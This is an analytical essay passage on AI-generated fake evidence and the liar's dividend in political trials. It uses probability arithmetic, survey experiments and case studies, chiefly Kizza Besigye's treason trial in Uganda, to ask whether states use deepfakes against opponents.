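The draft American rule assumes that the challenger can obtain something to examine. If the state holds the original, the rule's first step could harm the defendant, who must produce evidence of fabrication before the prosecution has to prove authenticity. Capra has proposed a list of facts that could help a challenger pass this step, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody that left an opportunity for tampering, and the absence of the original file when a party offers a copy. If judges accepted the last of these as sufficient,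 a prosecutor who withheld the original would have to prove that the copy was authentic.

New York's highest court may already have gone further. Capra reads one of its recent decisions as requiring the party that offers a video to show that it is not a deepfake, even when the challenger has presented no evidence that it is. That would protect a defendant who has no access to the police's files. It would also let any defendant contest a genuine recording without evidence, which is why the committee wants the challenger to present some first.

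## When everyone knows that evidence can be faked

Edward Cheng argues that people will come to trust a recording only as far as they trust whoever presents it. If he is right, cheap forgery should eventually stop working for the police who use it, because every forgery that people learn about makes the next police recording less convincing, even if it is genuine.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a listener's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Suppose police produce an incriminating recording in 80 per cent of cases where the accused is guilty and, through occasional forgery, in 1 per cent of cases where he is innocent. The ratio is then 80. Multiplying the listener's odds of guilt by this ratio gives the odds he should hold after hearing the recording. A listener who thinks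 there is a 10 per cent chance of guilt starts with odds of 1 to 9. The recording raises them to 80 to 9, or about 90 per cent. If forging becomes so easy that police produce a recording in 40 per cent of innocent cases, the ratio falls to 2, and the same listener ends up at about 18 per cent.

Police would presumably also forge recordings of guilty people when they had no genuine one. That would raise the 80 per cent to about 88, but the listener would still put the probability of guilt at only 20 per cent.

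A small amount of forgery does little harm to the police's credibility. This listener will think guilt more likely than innocence as long as the ratio stays above 9, so police can have recordings in up to about 9 per cent of cases against innocent people. A prudent ruler would therefore limit forgery. But an officer who forges a recording gets the full benefit of the resulting conviction, while all the country's police forces share the loss of credibility. Limiting forgery was easier when it required a team of specialists.

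### Why listeners may not adjust

The calculation assumes that listeners know how often police forge evidence, but they usually don't. The table shows what the same listener believes after hearing the recording if he is unsure whether police forge evidence rarely (in 1 per cent of cases against innocent people) or routinely (in 40 per cent).

| Listener's estimate of the chance that police forge routinely | Likelihood ratio | Belief in guilt |
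|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 90% |
| 10% | 16 | 64% |
| 50% | 4 | 30% |
| 100% | 2 | 18% |

People learn how common forgery is mainly from forgeries that are exposed, and good forgeries rarely are. Police could forge evidence routinely for years before the public realized how common it was.

People may also overestimate how much evidence is forged. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group AI-made videos, labelled as such, and another group human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and felt less sure of their own judgment. The study had only 100 participants, but *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports a similar tendency. Its participants knew that some clips might be AI-made, and they judged only 64 per cent of the authentic ones correctly. Such suspicion makes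 all recordings less convincing, so even a regime that has never forged one faces some doubt about its genuine ones and has less reason to avoid forgery.

Trust in the state matters as much as suspicion of recordings. Someone who thinks an arrested person is 70 per cent likely to be guilty will raise that to 82 per cent after seeing a recording that is only twice as likely to appear if the person is guilty as if they are innocent. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, most of the Chinese respondents believed the critic was guilty after reading one sentence, so a recording can do little more to convince people like them.

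Other people judge evidence by loyalty. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions on X to recordings from Sudan's civil war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). In March 2024 an Israeli presenter posted an AI-made recording in which the army's commander seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82 per cent distrusted the post and 9 per cent trusted it. But only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified had to do with AI. More than a third were attacks on the presenter. In another 16 per cent, commenters accepted the recording and defended what the commander appeared to say. One argued that the army might as well use the buildings, since the RSF would bomb them first.

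Popular comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and Mohamed had to infer people's beliefs from a line or two of text. Still, people who reject a fake because they dislike its source might accept an equally poor fake from a source they like. For committed supporters and opponents of a regime, the likelihood ratio may hardly matter.

Even a listener who correctly concludes that a recording is fake may think less of its victim. In a 2021 experiment, researchers showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a real political speech or a manipulated one. In the American fake, the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the fakes hurt reputations even among viewers who recognised them. In an experiment with 2,085 people, described in *Deepfakes as a Democratic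 Threat*, Dan (2025) found that fake scandal videos did substantial damage to reputations and text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the harm, but a dissident in a country without a free press cannot count on being fact-checked fairly. A regime that wants to disgrace a critic, as in disguised repression, might therefore gain from a recording that few people believe.

### Trials that nobody has to believe

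Some regimes may not care whether people believe their evidence. In *Ambiguities of Domination*, the political scientist Lisa Wedeen asks why Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled Syria for thirty years, spent scarce resources on praise that most Syrians, including the people who wrote it, did not believe. Official rhetoric even called him the country's "premier pharmacist".

Her earlier article, *Acting “As If”* (1998), opens with a story about a soldier, which she heard from a friend of his. A visiting officer ordered a regiment's soldiers to recount their dreams. One said he had climbed a ladder of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another had seen the leader crush the sun and then light up the earth with his own face. Others praised the leader in the same way, until this soldier said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged.

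Nobody can have believed the dreams the soldiers described. The officer learned only which soldiers would obey, and the soldiers learned that their comrades would too. Wedeen argues that the regime gained its power by making citizens "act as if" they believed in the cult, and that it cared less whether they actually did.

She was writing about a personality cult, but her argument also applies to trials. Someone who applauds a plausible confession may believe it, while someone who applauds an absurd one is probably obeying. On this view, the story about nails and powdered glass in the butter did not hurt the prosecution at the Moscow trials, and a fake recording does not hurt a prosecution even if listeners know it is fake.

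The political scientist Haifeng Huang tested a related idea among university students in China taking compulsory political education courses. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), about his study of the same name, reports that only 8 per cent said they had studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang concluded that the courses had persuaded them of the government's strength but not its merits.

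An experiment in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* supports him. In April 2016, Huang divided 598 Chinese internet users into four groups, showing three of them a different piece of crude propaganda each and the fourth nothing. The pieces were a gushing poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency, a vehement editorial against a businessman who had criticised the government, and a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely ridiculed television gala. On average, the people who read propaganda thought worse of their country and government and were more interested in moving abroad. They were also less willing to protest, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

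Chinese respondents might hide a willingness to protest out of fear, especially after reading an attack on a critic. But frightened respondents would presumably have praised the government too, and those who read the attack criticised it more. Huang calls the result a pathology because such propaganda deters protest now but reduces support that the regime may need if its power weakens.

### Does a free display still impress?

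The French historian Paul Veyne gave Trajan's Column in Rome as an example of propaganda that nobody reads. It is thirty metres tall, and people on the ground cannot make out most of its carvings. Veyne thought the excess served a purpose: "The expression of a superiority is only undoubted when it is excessive."

If the excess of a show trial impresses people because it is expensive, generative AI ought to remove that effect. Suppose that 90 per cent of strong regimes and 20 per cent of weak ones could stage a large show trial. An official who thought his government equally likely to be strong or weak would be 82 per cent sure it was strong after watching one. If any government can generate a hundred hours of confessions overnight, he learns nothing about his government's strength from watching them.

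However, Huang distinguishes how hard propaganda is to produce from how hard it is to impose on a country. He suggests that lower-level officials may find crude messages easier to write than subtle ones, but says that only a strong state can make the whole country sit through them. The poem in his experiment may have taken very little effort to write, yet participants who read it became less willing to protest. It seems to have deterred them by reminding them that the state could print such a thing and that nobody would publicly object.

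The most impressive part of a show trial is seeing particular people submit. A defendant who recites the script in court while his colleagues nod shows that the state can make them all obey, whereas a generated video of an absent man confessing shows only that the state controls a television station, which everyone already knew. Regimes that use trials to display power therefore have good reason to keep the live confession and use synthetic exhibits only to support it. An obvious fake could itself display power if the judge solemnly accepted it and no lawyer dared to object.

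Displays also work through what people think their neighbours believe. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, found that propaganda can control dissent more effectively by exploiting people's perceptions of others than by targeting people directly. A viewer who sees through a forged recording may stay at home because he assumes that everyone else was taken in. Cheap forging therefore undermines its own deterrent effect only if people doubt the recordings and know that others doubt them too.

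### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt about recordings helps anyone incriminated by a genuine one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in a 2019 article. According to a summary by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, they argue that people who learn that deepfakes are increasingly realistic will more readily believe false claims that real footage is AI-made. Warning the public about deepfakes could therefore make such lies more effective.

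Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an invented response from the politician. In most of the experiments, the politician either kept silent, blamed the general spread of misinformation, or blamed opponents for spreading lies.

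Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each false claim raised support for the politician compared with silence. "None" means no statistically significant gain.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed general misinformation | 0.19 | 0.24 | None | None |
| Blamed opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | None | 0.14 |

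After reading about a scandal in 2021, 44 per cent of participants opposed a politician who kept silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the story misinformation. The claims reduced opposition among supporters of both parties. They did not reduce trust in the media, and they reduced belief in the scandal itself only in the last experiment, which used a clearer question.

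The false claims also worked better than an apology, but their advantage over a plain denial was too small to be statistically reliable. Some of the dividend may therefore be the benefit liars have always gotten from denying things.

These experiments predate current video generators, so their weak results for video may be out of date. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent. A later test points towards a larger effect. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Half of the participants then read an invented apology, and half read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake.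 Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0. The false claim also made participants more likely to think that the clip was manipulated.

This does not show that the dividend for video has grown since 2022. The apology may have lowered the scores because it admits the offence, and the study had no comparison group in which the politician kept silent. The sample was also small and mostly students. Still, participants who saw the first politician's clip and then read his apology were on average undecided about whether the clip was real, although he had just acknowledged it.

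Both teams studied politicians in a democracy. A government that denies beating a prisoner has further advantages, including control of the news and of the prisoner. Independent courts may be harder than the public to persuade that real evidence is fake. *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that several people had tried to dismiss incriminating videos as deepfakes in American courts and that all had failed. In Sudan in July 2023, a politician, Mubarak Ardol, called a genuine leaked recording of himself AI-made, but 91 per cent of the 105 comments that Mohamed analysed rejected his claim. Some pointed out that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and a satnav in the background, an argument that was good then but is much weaker now.

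### Doubt in Iran

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) collects cases in which people dismissed genuine evidence of violence as AI-made. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks showed that it was authentic. The Iranian state had likewise spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

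Some people create doubt about real evidence by altering it. In April 2024 somebody used AI to give an injured man a third leg in a genuine photograph from a hospital in Gaza. The altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator found the original, but the altered picture kept spreading. Alimardani and Rigot argue that such fakes succeed even if fact-checkers debunk them, because they create "an interval of doubt" in which people form their first impression.

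That is plausible, but the article relies on examples and does not measure how many people changed their minds, or for how long. The effect of AI is also hard to separate from distrust that existed before it. In June 2025, for example, many Iranians thought their government was exaggerating the deaths from Israeli and American strikes, because it had lied to them for decades.

The best-documented Iranian case followed the arrest of many people after protests in January 2026. On 21 April, President Donald Trump posted the faces of eight women, with a screenshot of a claim that Iran was about to hang them, and asked for their release. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, explains that the women were real but somebody had visibly retouched their photographs, probably with AI, smoothing the skin and adding black backgrounds. She counts six of the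 women as verified and cites an Oslo human rights group for the arrest or disappearance of the other two.

The judiciary called the post "fake news" the same day, saying that some of the women were free and that the others faced prison at most. But a revolutionary court had sentenced one of them, Bita Hemmati, to death days earlier, in a case that relied on broadcast forced confessions. Another, Mahboubeh Shabani, faced a capital charge for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle. Two were girls arrested at 15 and 16. After Trump announced that the women would be spared, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted its own images of eight AI-generated women, said they would hang the next day, and thanked ChatGPT.

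Alimardani concludes that the retouched pictures made the women's cases harder to defend. The embassy's joke supports her, since it only works if readers think the original pictures are fake too. But the judiciary's reply, as she quotes it, addressed the executions, not the photographs. The false claim that all eight were about to be hanged gave the authorities something they could truthfully deny, and it might have done so even if the pictures had not been retouched. The link to AI is more direct in another case. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners being taken to a military base to serve as human shields. The judiciary formally exposed the video as fake and used it to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners in general.

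### Who loses more

Cheap forging therefore weakens both the state's fake recordings of a dissident and his own genuine footage of what the state does. To illustrate the effect on genuine footage, suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that police beat a certain prisoner, and then sees a film of the beating. If such a film would exist in 30 per cent of the cases where a beating took place and in 0.5 per cent of the cases where none did, the film is 60 times as likely to exist if the beating happened, and his belief rises to 94 per cent. If fakes raise the 0.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the film is only 3 times as likely, and his belief rises to only 43 per cent.

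In the earlier example, the police recording lost even more, falling from 90 to 18 per cent. On these invented figures, the dissident is better off. But a state that can no longer persuade people with recordings still has vague laws, planted drugs and frightened witnesses, while a beaten prisoner may have only a film. The state can also offer the original file and a certificate from its own laboratory. People who film the police often have to remove identifying data to protect themselves, which makes their footage easier to dismiss.

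General doubt may not help the dissident's denials much either. Schiff and colleagues suggest that if viewers tend to believe video, people who truthfully call a deepfake fake will get little "truth-teller's dividend". That may have changed as people have grown more suspicious. But Mohamed found commenters used Ardol's bad reputation as a reason to reject his denial, and state media can give a dissident a bad reputation well before the trial.

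A government can also punish people for posting genuine footage. Sudan's cybercrime law provides for four years in prison, flogging or both for online disinformation intended to "diminish the prestige of the state". Under such a law, officials can claim that a genuine video was made with AI and prosecute whoever posted it for spreading disinformation with that intent.

The dissident's best protection is more footage from other people, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Three films of the same beating from unconnected witnesses, each with a ratio of only 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise the onlooker's belief that the beating happened from 20 to 87 per cent. A regime cannot easily copy this method, since its recordings all come from the same police, and a listener who suspects one will suspect the rest. But it can reduce the number of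 people who have footage. In January 2026 guards at Iranian checkpoints searched people's phones and detained anyone who had footage of the protests. The photographs that Alimardani received from Shiraz showed only blood on the pavement, because the people who took them could not risk raising their phones.

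## Recordings in recent political trials

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of state prosecutors using AI-made media in court against a political opponent. English-language news, fact-checks and human rights reports on Russia, Belarus, Iran, Venezuela, Myanmar, China, Turkey and several African countries seem to contain allegations and false alarms but no proven example.

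Prosecutors may still have used a few forged recordings. A good forgery would pass as an ordinary exhibit, and Russia and Belarus hear many political cases behind closed doors. Routine, careless use would be harder to hide, because one mistake can expose a whole batch of files, as a typeface did in Turkey. The table lists the cases that come closest.

| Case | Claim about AI | What is known |
|---|---|---|
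| England, 2026 | A Derbyshire police officer used AI to create evidence | Police opened a criminal investigation, which has proved nothing yet |
| Texas, 2026 | An informant's false audiovisual evidence may have been AI-made | The evidence was false, but nobody has established how he made it |
| Uganda, 2024 to 2026 | Recordings of Kizza Besigye are AI-made | The two sides disagree, and no court has ruled on it |
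| Myanmar, 2021 | A minister's televised confession was a deepfake | It was probably a real man speaking under pressure |
| Iran, 2026 | A video of political prisoners was AI-made | It was, but an opposition broadcaster had shared it and the judiciary exposed it |

Neither the English nor the Texan case is known to involve a political opponent, so the only open allegation of the kind this survey looked for is from Uganda.

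### The leaked recordings of Kizza Besigye

Kizza Besigye was once the personal doctor of Yoweri Museveni, who has been Uganda's president since 1986. He broke with Museveni in 2000 and then ran against him four times. In 2005 the state charged him with treason and rape, and a judge later acquitted him of rape.

On 16 November 2024 Besigye disappeared in Nairobi, Kenya. Amnesty International's *Opposition politician’s abduction in Kenya* (2024) reports that his family eventually confirmed he was in a military jail in Kampala, Uganda. His lawyers accuse Kenya of colluding in the abduction, which the Kenyan government denies.

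New Vision, a state-owned newspaper, reported on leaked audio in which a man who sounds like Besigye discusses buying weapons, including drones. His lawyers and supporters dispute the recordings, and many of them believe AI generated the voice. Truth Africa's *A variety of tactics are being used to silence dissent in Uganda* reports that analysts and fact-checkers flagged some of the recordings shared online as manipulated or AI-generated.

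That finding is weak evidence about the prosecution's exhibits, because anyone could have posted a fake alongside genuine leaks. Detectors also often misjudge compressed audio. A genuine recording would have damaged Besigye's reputation as much as a fake, which weakens the argument by some supporters that the leak was meant to smear him and that a state with serious evidence would have saved it for the trial.

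### Hidden cameras

The Observer's *Besigye misses treason trial as state witness testifies* (2026) reports that the treason trial opened at the High Court in Kampala on 18 August 2026 without Besigye, who was in prison. His aide Obeid Lutale and an army captain, Denis Oola, are on trial with him. *Besigye treason trial resumes today* (Anderah, 2026) reports that prosecutors say the plotters met in Switzerland, Greece, Kenya and Uganda between October 2023 and November 2024. They also say Besigye took 5,000 US dollars to send 36 people to Kisumu, in Kenya, for training. All three deny the charges.

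The first witness was Andrew Wilson, a private investigator who had secretly recorded the meetings. Odeng (2026), in *Besigye treason case resumes as court hears audio evidence*, calls him American, while other reporters call him Kurdish. Wilson testified that Joel Wakayima, a Ugandan living in Switzerland, had asked him to supply grenades, drones and missiles and to arrange training. Wilson then decided to cooperate with Ugandan security agencies.

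Wilson says he met Besigye and Wakayima at a Geneva hotel on 28 November 2023. *Andrew Wilson Tells Court of Special Power Bank* (The Independent, Kampala, 2026) reports that Besigye suggested moving to his own flat, but Wilson declined because he had already fitted another flat with recording equipment, including cameras hidden in a power bank.

Wilson showed the court eleven devices, including a listening device he had hidden in a flower pot and cameras in a wall charger and a necklace. He called them cheap, according to the headline of the Daily Monitor's *I used cheap recording gadgets in Besigye meeting* (2026). According to *Orlando's Evidence* (2026), a report on the African news aggregator allAfrica, the video that prosecutors played on 24 August showed Besigye in a meeting, but the sound was so bad that people could hardly follow it. Some covered their ears, and others walked out.

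Wilson had to explain parts of the conversations to the judge, according to Pulse Uganda's *Besigye family says he was at Kasangati home*. For those parts, the recording added little to his own account.

Wilson also seems to have proposed some of the plot. Pulse Uganda reports his testimony that he suggested assassinating Museveni if the group was serious, and that Besigye and Wakayima agreed. He said his associates were ready to provide 5 million dollars. He also repeatedly suggested involving another opposition leader, Bobi Wine, which Besigye refused. The case could therefore be one of entrapment even if the recordings are entirely genuine. Entrapment may be a better argument for Besigye's supporters than the claim about AI.

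### The pistols

The original case against Besigye did not depend on recordings. The state first charged him in a military court, and the charges included illegal possession of two pistols and eight rounds of ammunition, according to Sebalu, a reporter for the radio station KFM. Besigye's wife, Winnie Byanyima, said the people who arrested him had planted the guns, allAfrica reported.

allAfrica's *Andrew Wilson Says Kenyan Police Planted Guns in Dr. Besigye Arrest* (2026) reports that Lutale's lawyer cross-examined Wilson, a prosecution witness, in September 2026. Wilson said Kenyan police had rented the Nairobi apartment and planted two pistols and counterfeit money in it, and that he had then lured Besigye and Lutale there. He said he had unloaded the guns himself for safety. The defence pointed out that any fingerprints on them would be his.

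Wilson is not a very reliable witness, because he first told the court that Lutale took part in the discussion, then said that Lutale had stayed silent apart from a greeting. But his testimony about the guns is more believable because it hurt the side that called him. If it is true, the forgers planted evidence using two guns and a rented room, and did not need advanced technology.

The prosecution had not produced the pistols in court. *Besigye trial* (Kabahumuza and Odeng, 2026) reports that a detective, Benedict Odyek, said police had put them in classified stores after deciding that they were irrelevant. By then, the firearms charges had already helped to keep Besigye in military detention until February 2025, when prosecutors switched to treason in a civilian court shortly after the Supreme Court ruled that military courts could not try civilians. Wilson's admission came 22 months after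 the arrest, and Besigye stayed in prison.

### Who held the recordings

The table combines Odyek's testimony, in The Observer's *Police paid Makerere Shs 59.32m to transcribe Besigye audio recordings* (2026), with Wilson's account to reconstruct part of the chain of custody.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Wilson records meetings in Geneva and Athens, among other places |
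| Not reported | Wilson copies his recordings to a hard drive and gives some to military intelligence |
| Soon after November 2024 | Leaked audio reaches the press |
| 21 and 27 March 2025 | Police receive most of the devices |
| 2 September 2025 | Odyek collects the police laboratory's report and a drive of extracted files |
| 5 September 2025 | Makerere University, in Kampala, receives a selection for transcription |
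| 9 September 2025 | Police receive the remaining devices |

Police received the first devices nearly sixteen months after the Geneva meeting. A hash taken in March 2025 could show that nobody altered the files after that date, but not that nobody had altered them before. If the leaked audio was genuine, it must have come from Wilson, military intelligence or someone they had given a copy to. The devices that arrived on 9 September came too late to be included in the laboratory's report, so a fair court would ask who examined them.

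James Birungi, the general who received Wilson's reports, has spent almost a year in detention on charges of fabricating intelligence reports about terrorism. The charges are unproven and do not show that he tampered with these recordings. If they are true, however, Wilson's reports went to someone who was willing to invent threats.

Accounts of the recordings' length also differ. Detective Odyek said that the files ran for 24 hours and 43 minutes and that the university charged 40,000 shillings a minute. In allAfrica's *Police Spent Shs59.3 Million to Transcribe Audio, Videos in Besigye Treason Case* (2026), the lecturer who handled the work gives 25 hours and 21 minutes, at 70,000 shillings a minute. Only Odyek's figures match the bill of 59.32 million shillings, roughly 16,000 dollars. The lecturer's figures would give about 106 million shillings. A reporter may have misheard the lecturer,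 but if 38 minutes were lost or added, that would matter because the case is about what people said.

The defence objected to the transcript because prosecutors had not yet entered into evidence the flash drive it came from. A state attorney replied that he was offering only the witness's signed report and that the objection to the drive was premature. Presenting the transcript first helps the prosecution, because a clean typed transcript is much more persuasive than a recording that nobody can hear.

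Wilson had also given police written permission to examine only five devices. allAfrica's *Besigye Treason Trial* (2026) reports that the hard drive was not one of them, and that Odyek accepted that the law did not let him extract data from devices outside those five. Police had a magistrate's order too, which the defence said it had never seen. The judge told prosecutors to hand over the outstanding documents, but he admitted the order unless someone shows that it is not authentic.

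Besigye has no lawyer in the trial. Ugandan authorities had earlier kept out his Kenyan lead counsel, Martha Karua, and arrested another of his lawyers, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ugandan opposition figure collapses in court, party official says*. Prosecutors also asked the court to punish a third lawyer, Eron Kiiza, for posts on X that criticised the evidence and attacked a witness's credibility (Kabahumuza and Odeng (2026), in *DPP wants Besigye lawyer jailed over alleged contemptuous X-posts*). The admission about the pistols came out only because Lutale had a lawyer to ask about them.

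Ugandan courts can be strict about recordings. In October 2026 another High Court judge struck out a video that a losing parliamentary candidate had submitted in an election petition. allAfrica's *Court Strikes Out Video Evidence in Mayanja's Election Petition Against Kyofatogabye* (2026) reports that the candidate's opponents had asked who recorded it, on what device and when. The cases differ because Wilson can answer all three questions about his own recordings. But a state can supply a witness to answer them more easily than a candidate can when the footage came from a frightened voter.

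### What outsiders could check in Geneva

Most of the alleged meetings were outside Uganda, so foreign records could confirm or contradict them. Besigye's family says he was at home in Kasangati, near Kampala, on the date of an alleged Geneva meeting. Swiss border records, airline records or a stamp in his passport could settle where he was, much as a French visa and a university's stamps helped to settle where Leon Sedov was in 1932. Prosecutors say they will use immigration records and telephone data. A wrong date would damage Wilson's account but would not prove that the meeting never happened.

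Police have not looked for such evidence at the alleged meeting places in Switzerland, Belgium and Kenya. Odyek said that he and his two colleagues never went there, and told the court that they had no need to because they already had video. This reasoning is circular if the video's authenticity is in doubt. On a visit, they could have checked whether the room in the footage matched a real flat and asked the landlord who rented it.

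By 25 November 2026, three prosecution witnesses had testified and the fourth was due. There seems to be no published forensic examination by an independent expert. Based on what has come out so far, Besigye probably met Wilson, since the video shows him at a meeting, but what he said there is much less certain. There is no good evidence that AI made the exhibits.

### Why not simply generate the audio?

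In 2024, a cloned voice could cost as little as a dollar a month. One explanation for flying to Geneva with a camera in a power bank instead is that the operation began in 2023. The tools available then could easily clone one voice for a short clip, but they could not produce hours of video of several people talking in a real room. That reason is much weaker now.

The operation may also have cost the state less than it appears. Wilson complained that Uganda had provided extremely limited resources, and he claimed to have been collecting intelligence, not evidence. He refused to answer some questions about how he travelled and who had helped him, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost.

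The human operation also brought Besigye to a room in Nairobi, at Wilson's invitation, which a synthetic recording could not have done. Real meetings leave hotel bookings and border stamps, which support the story when outsiders check it. Even if the state had generated 25 hours of conversation, it would still have needed a witness to swear that he had recorded it.

Using Wilson had a drawback, because he had to answer a defence lawyer's questions. He told the court about the pistols, his own part in the plot and Oola, whom he did not know. An officer who had generated the audio alone would have had fewer secrets to reveal in court, but he could have said much less to support it.

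A forger can also combine the two methods. Someone with 25 hours of genuine recordings needs to change only a sentence or two, and very poor sound would help to hide the joins. The hotel, the flight and the faces would be real, so most outside checks would confirm the story. No public evidence shows that anyone did this to Wilson's recordings. To rule it out, a defence expert would need the original devices and enough time to examine them.

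### Lissu and Masra

Elsewhere in Africa, prosecutors have recently won convictions against opposition leaders over what they said in public. Tanzanian police arrested Tundu Lissu, who leads the country's main opposition party, in April 2025 after he addressed a rally for electoral reform. His slogan was "No Reforms, No Election". Prosecutors charged him with treason, which can carry the death penalty.

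Lissu defended himself. According to allAfrica's *Tanzania Opposition Leader Lissu Cleared of Treason but Jailed for Incitement* (2026), he said prosecutors had taken his remarks out of context, which is a different complaint from forgery. The Citizen, a Tanzanian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that he also argued that police witnesses contradicted each other. In February the court had refused to let the state introduce new evidence.

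On 6 November 2026 three judges acquitted Lissu of treason and sentenced him to four years in prison for inciting people to disrupt the election. ABC News' *Tanzania opposition leader Lissu sentenced to 4 years for incitement* (2026) reports that they found prosecutors had not proved he intended to intimidate the government. The judges therefore applied some standard of proof, which may have saved his life. But the dispute was about what his words meant, so better forgery tools would have helped neither side much. By then Lissu had spent more than 18 months in detention, including throughout the October 2025 election, which President Samia Suluhu Hassan won with 98 per cent of the vote.

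In Chad, prosecutors blamed former prime minister Succès Masra's social media posts for clashes between herders and farmers that killed at least 42 people in May 2025. Asiedu's *When courts become weapons* describes a mass trial of Masra and 74 others. In August 2025 the court acquitted at least nine of them and sentenced the rest, including Masra, to 20 years each.

Asiedu counts the case among those in which African governments use fabricated charges, but he does not identify a forged exhibit, and Masra's lawyers complained of empty files. Prosecutors have little reason to forge evidence when a court will impose dozens of identical sentences on thin evidence.

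### The confession in Myanmar

The 2021 video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon, is still the best-known supposed deepfake in a political prosecution. It was probably a coerced confession from a man the army was holding. In April 2022 a court under military control sentenced Aung San Suu Kyi to five years in prison for taking gold and cash from him.

Viewers argued about a detector's score, and the mistaken label may have distracted them from the more important question of how the army treated a detained man. It also gave the army an easy reply, since the man in the video was real. Besigye's supporters face the same danger. If a competent examination finds no trace of AI in Wilson's recordings, the state will present that as proof of its whole case, although the finding would not address entrapment or the planted pistols.

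### Deepfakes that praise rulers

African governments and their supporters use deepfakes, mostly outside the courts. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* argues that regimes use synthetic media to inflate their popularity and drown out scrutiny. Its main example is Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Hundreds of fake clips show pop stars and Donald Trump endorsing him, or his supporters gathering in larger crowds than the Pope's. The paper also names the Rwandan government and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces as early users of deepfakes and AI-powered propaganda.

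The article does not establish who made most of the Traoré clips, and it notes that the largest number of posts promoting his myth often comes from outside Burkina Faso. Admirers or people earning money from views may have made some of the clips. People with other aims can also make fakes of rulers. A fact-check on allAfrica showed that a video circulating in Uganda in late 2025 combined real footage of Museveni at a rally with AI-generated speech, so that he seemed to talk about Bobi Wine. The fact-checkers found the original by matching his hand gestures to a live stream of the same rally.

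Synthetic media is much easier to use for praise than for prosecution. A clip of a pop star admiring a general needs no chain of custody, and nobody cross-examines its makers. If fact-checkers expose it, the makers can post a new one the same day. A prosecutor who submits a fake has to defend that file, sometimes for months, against people who may find another copy of the original.
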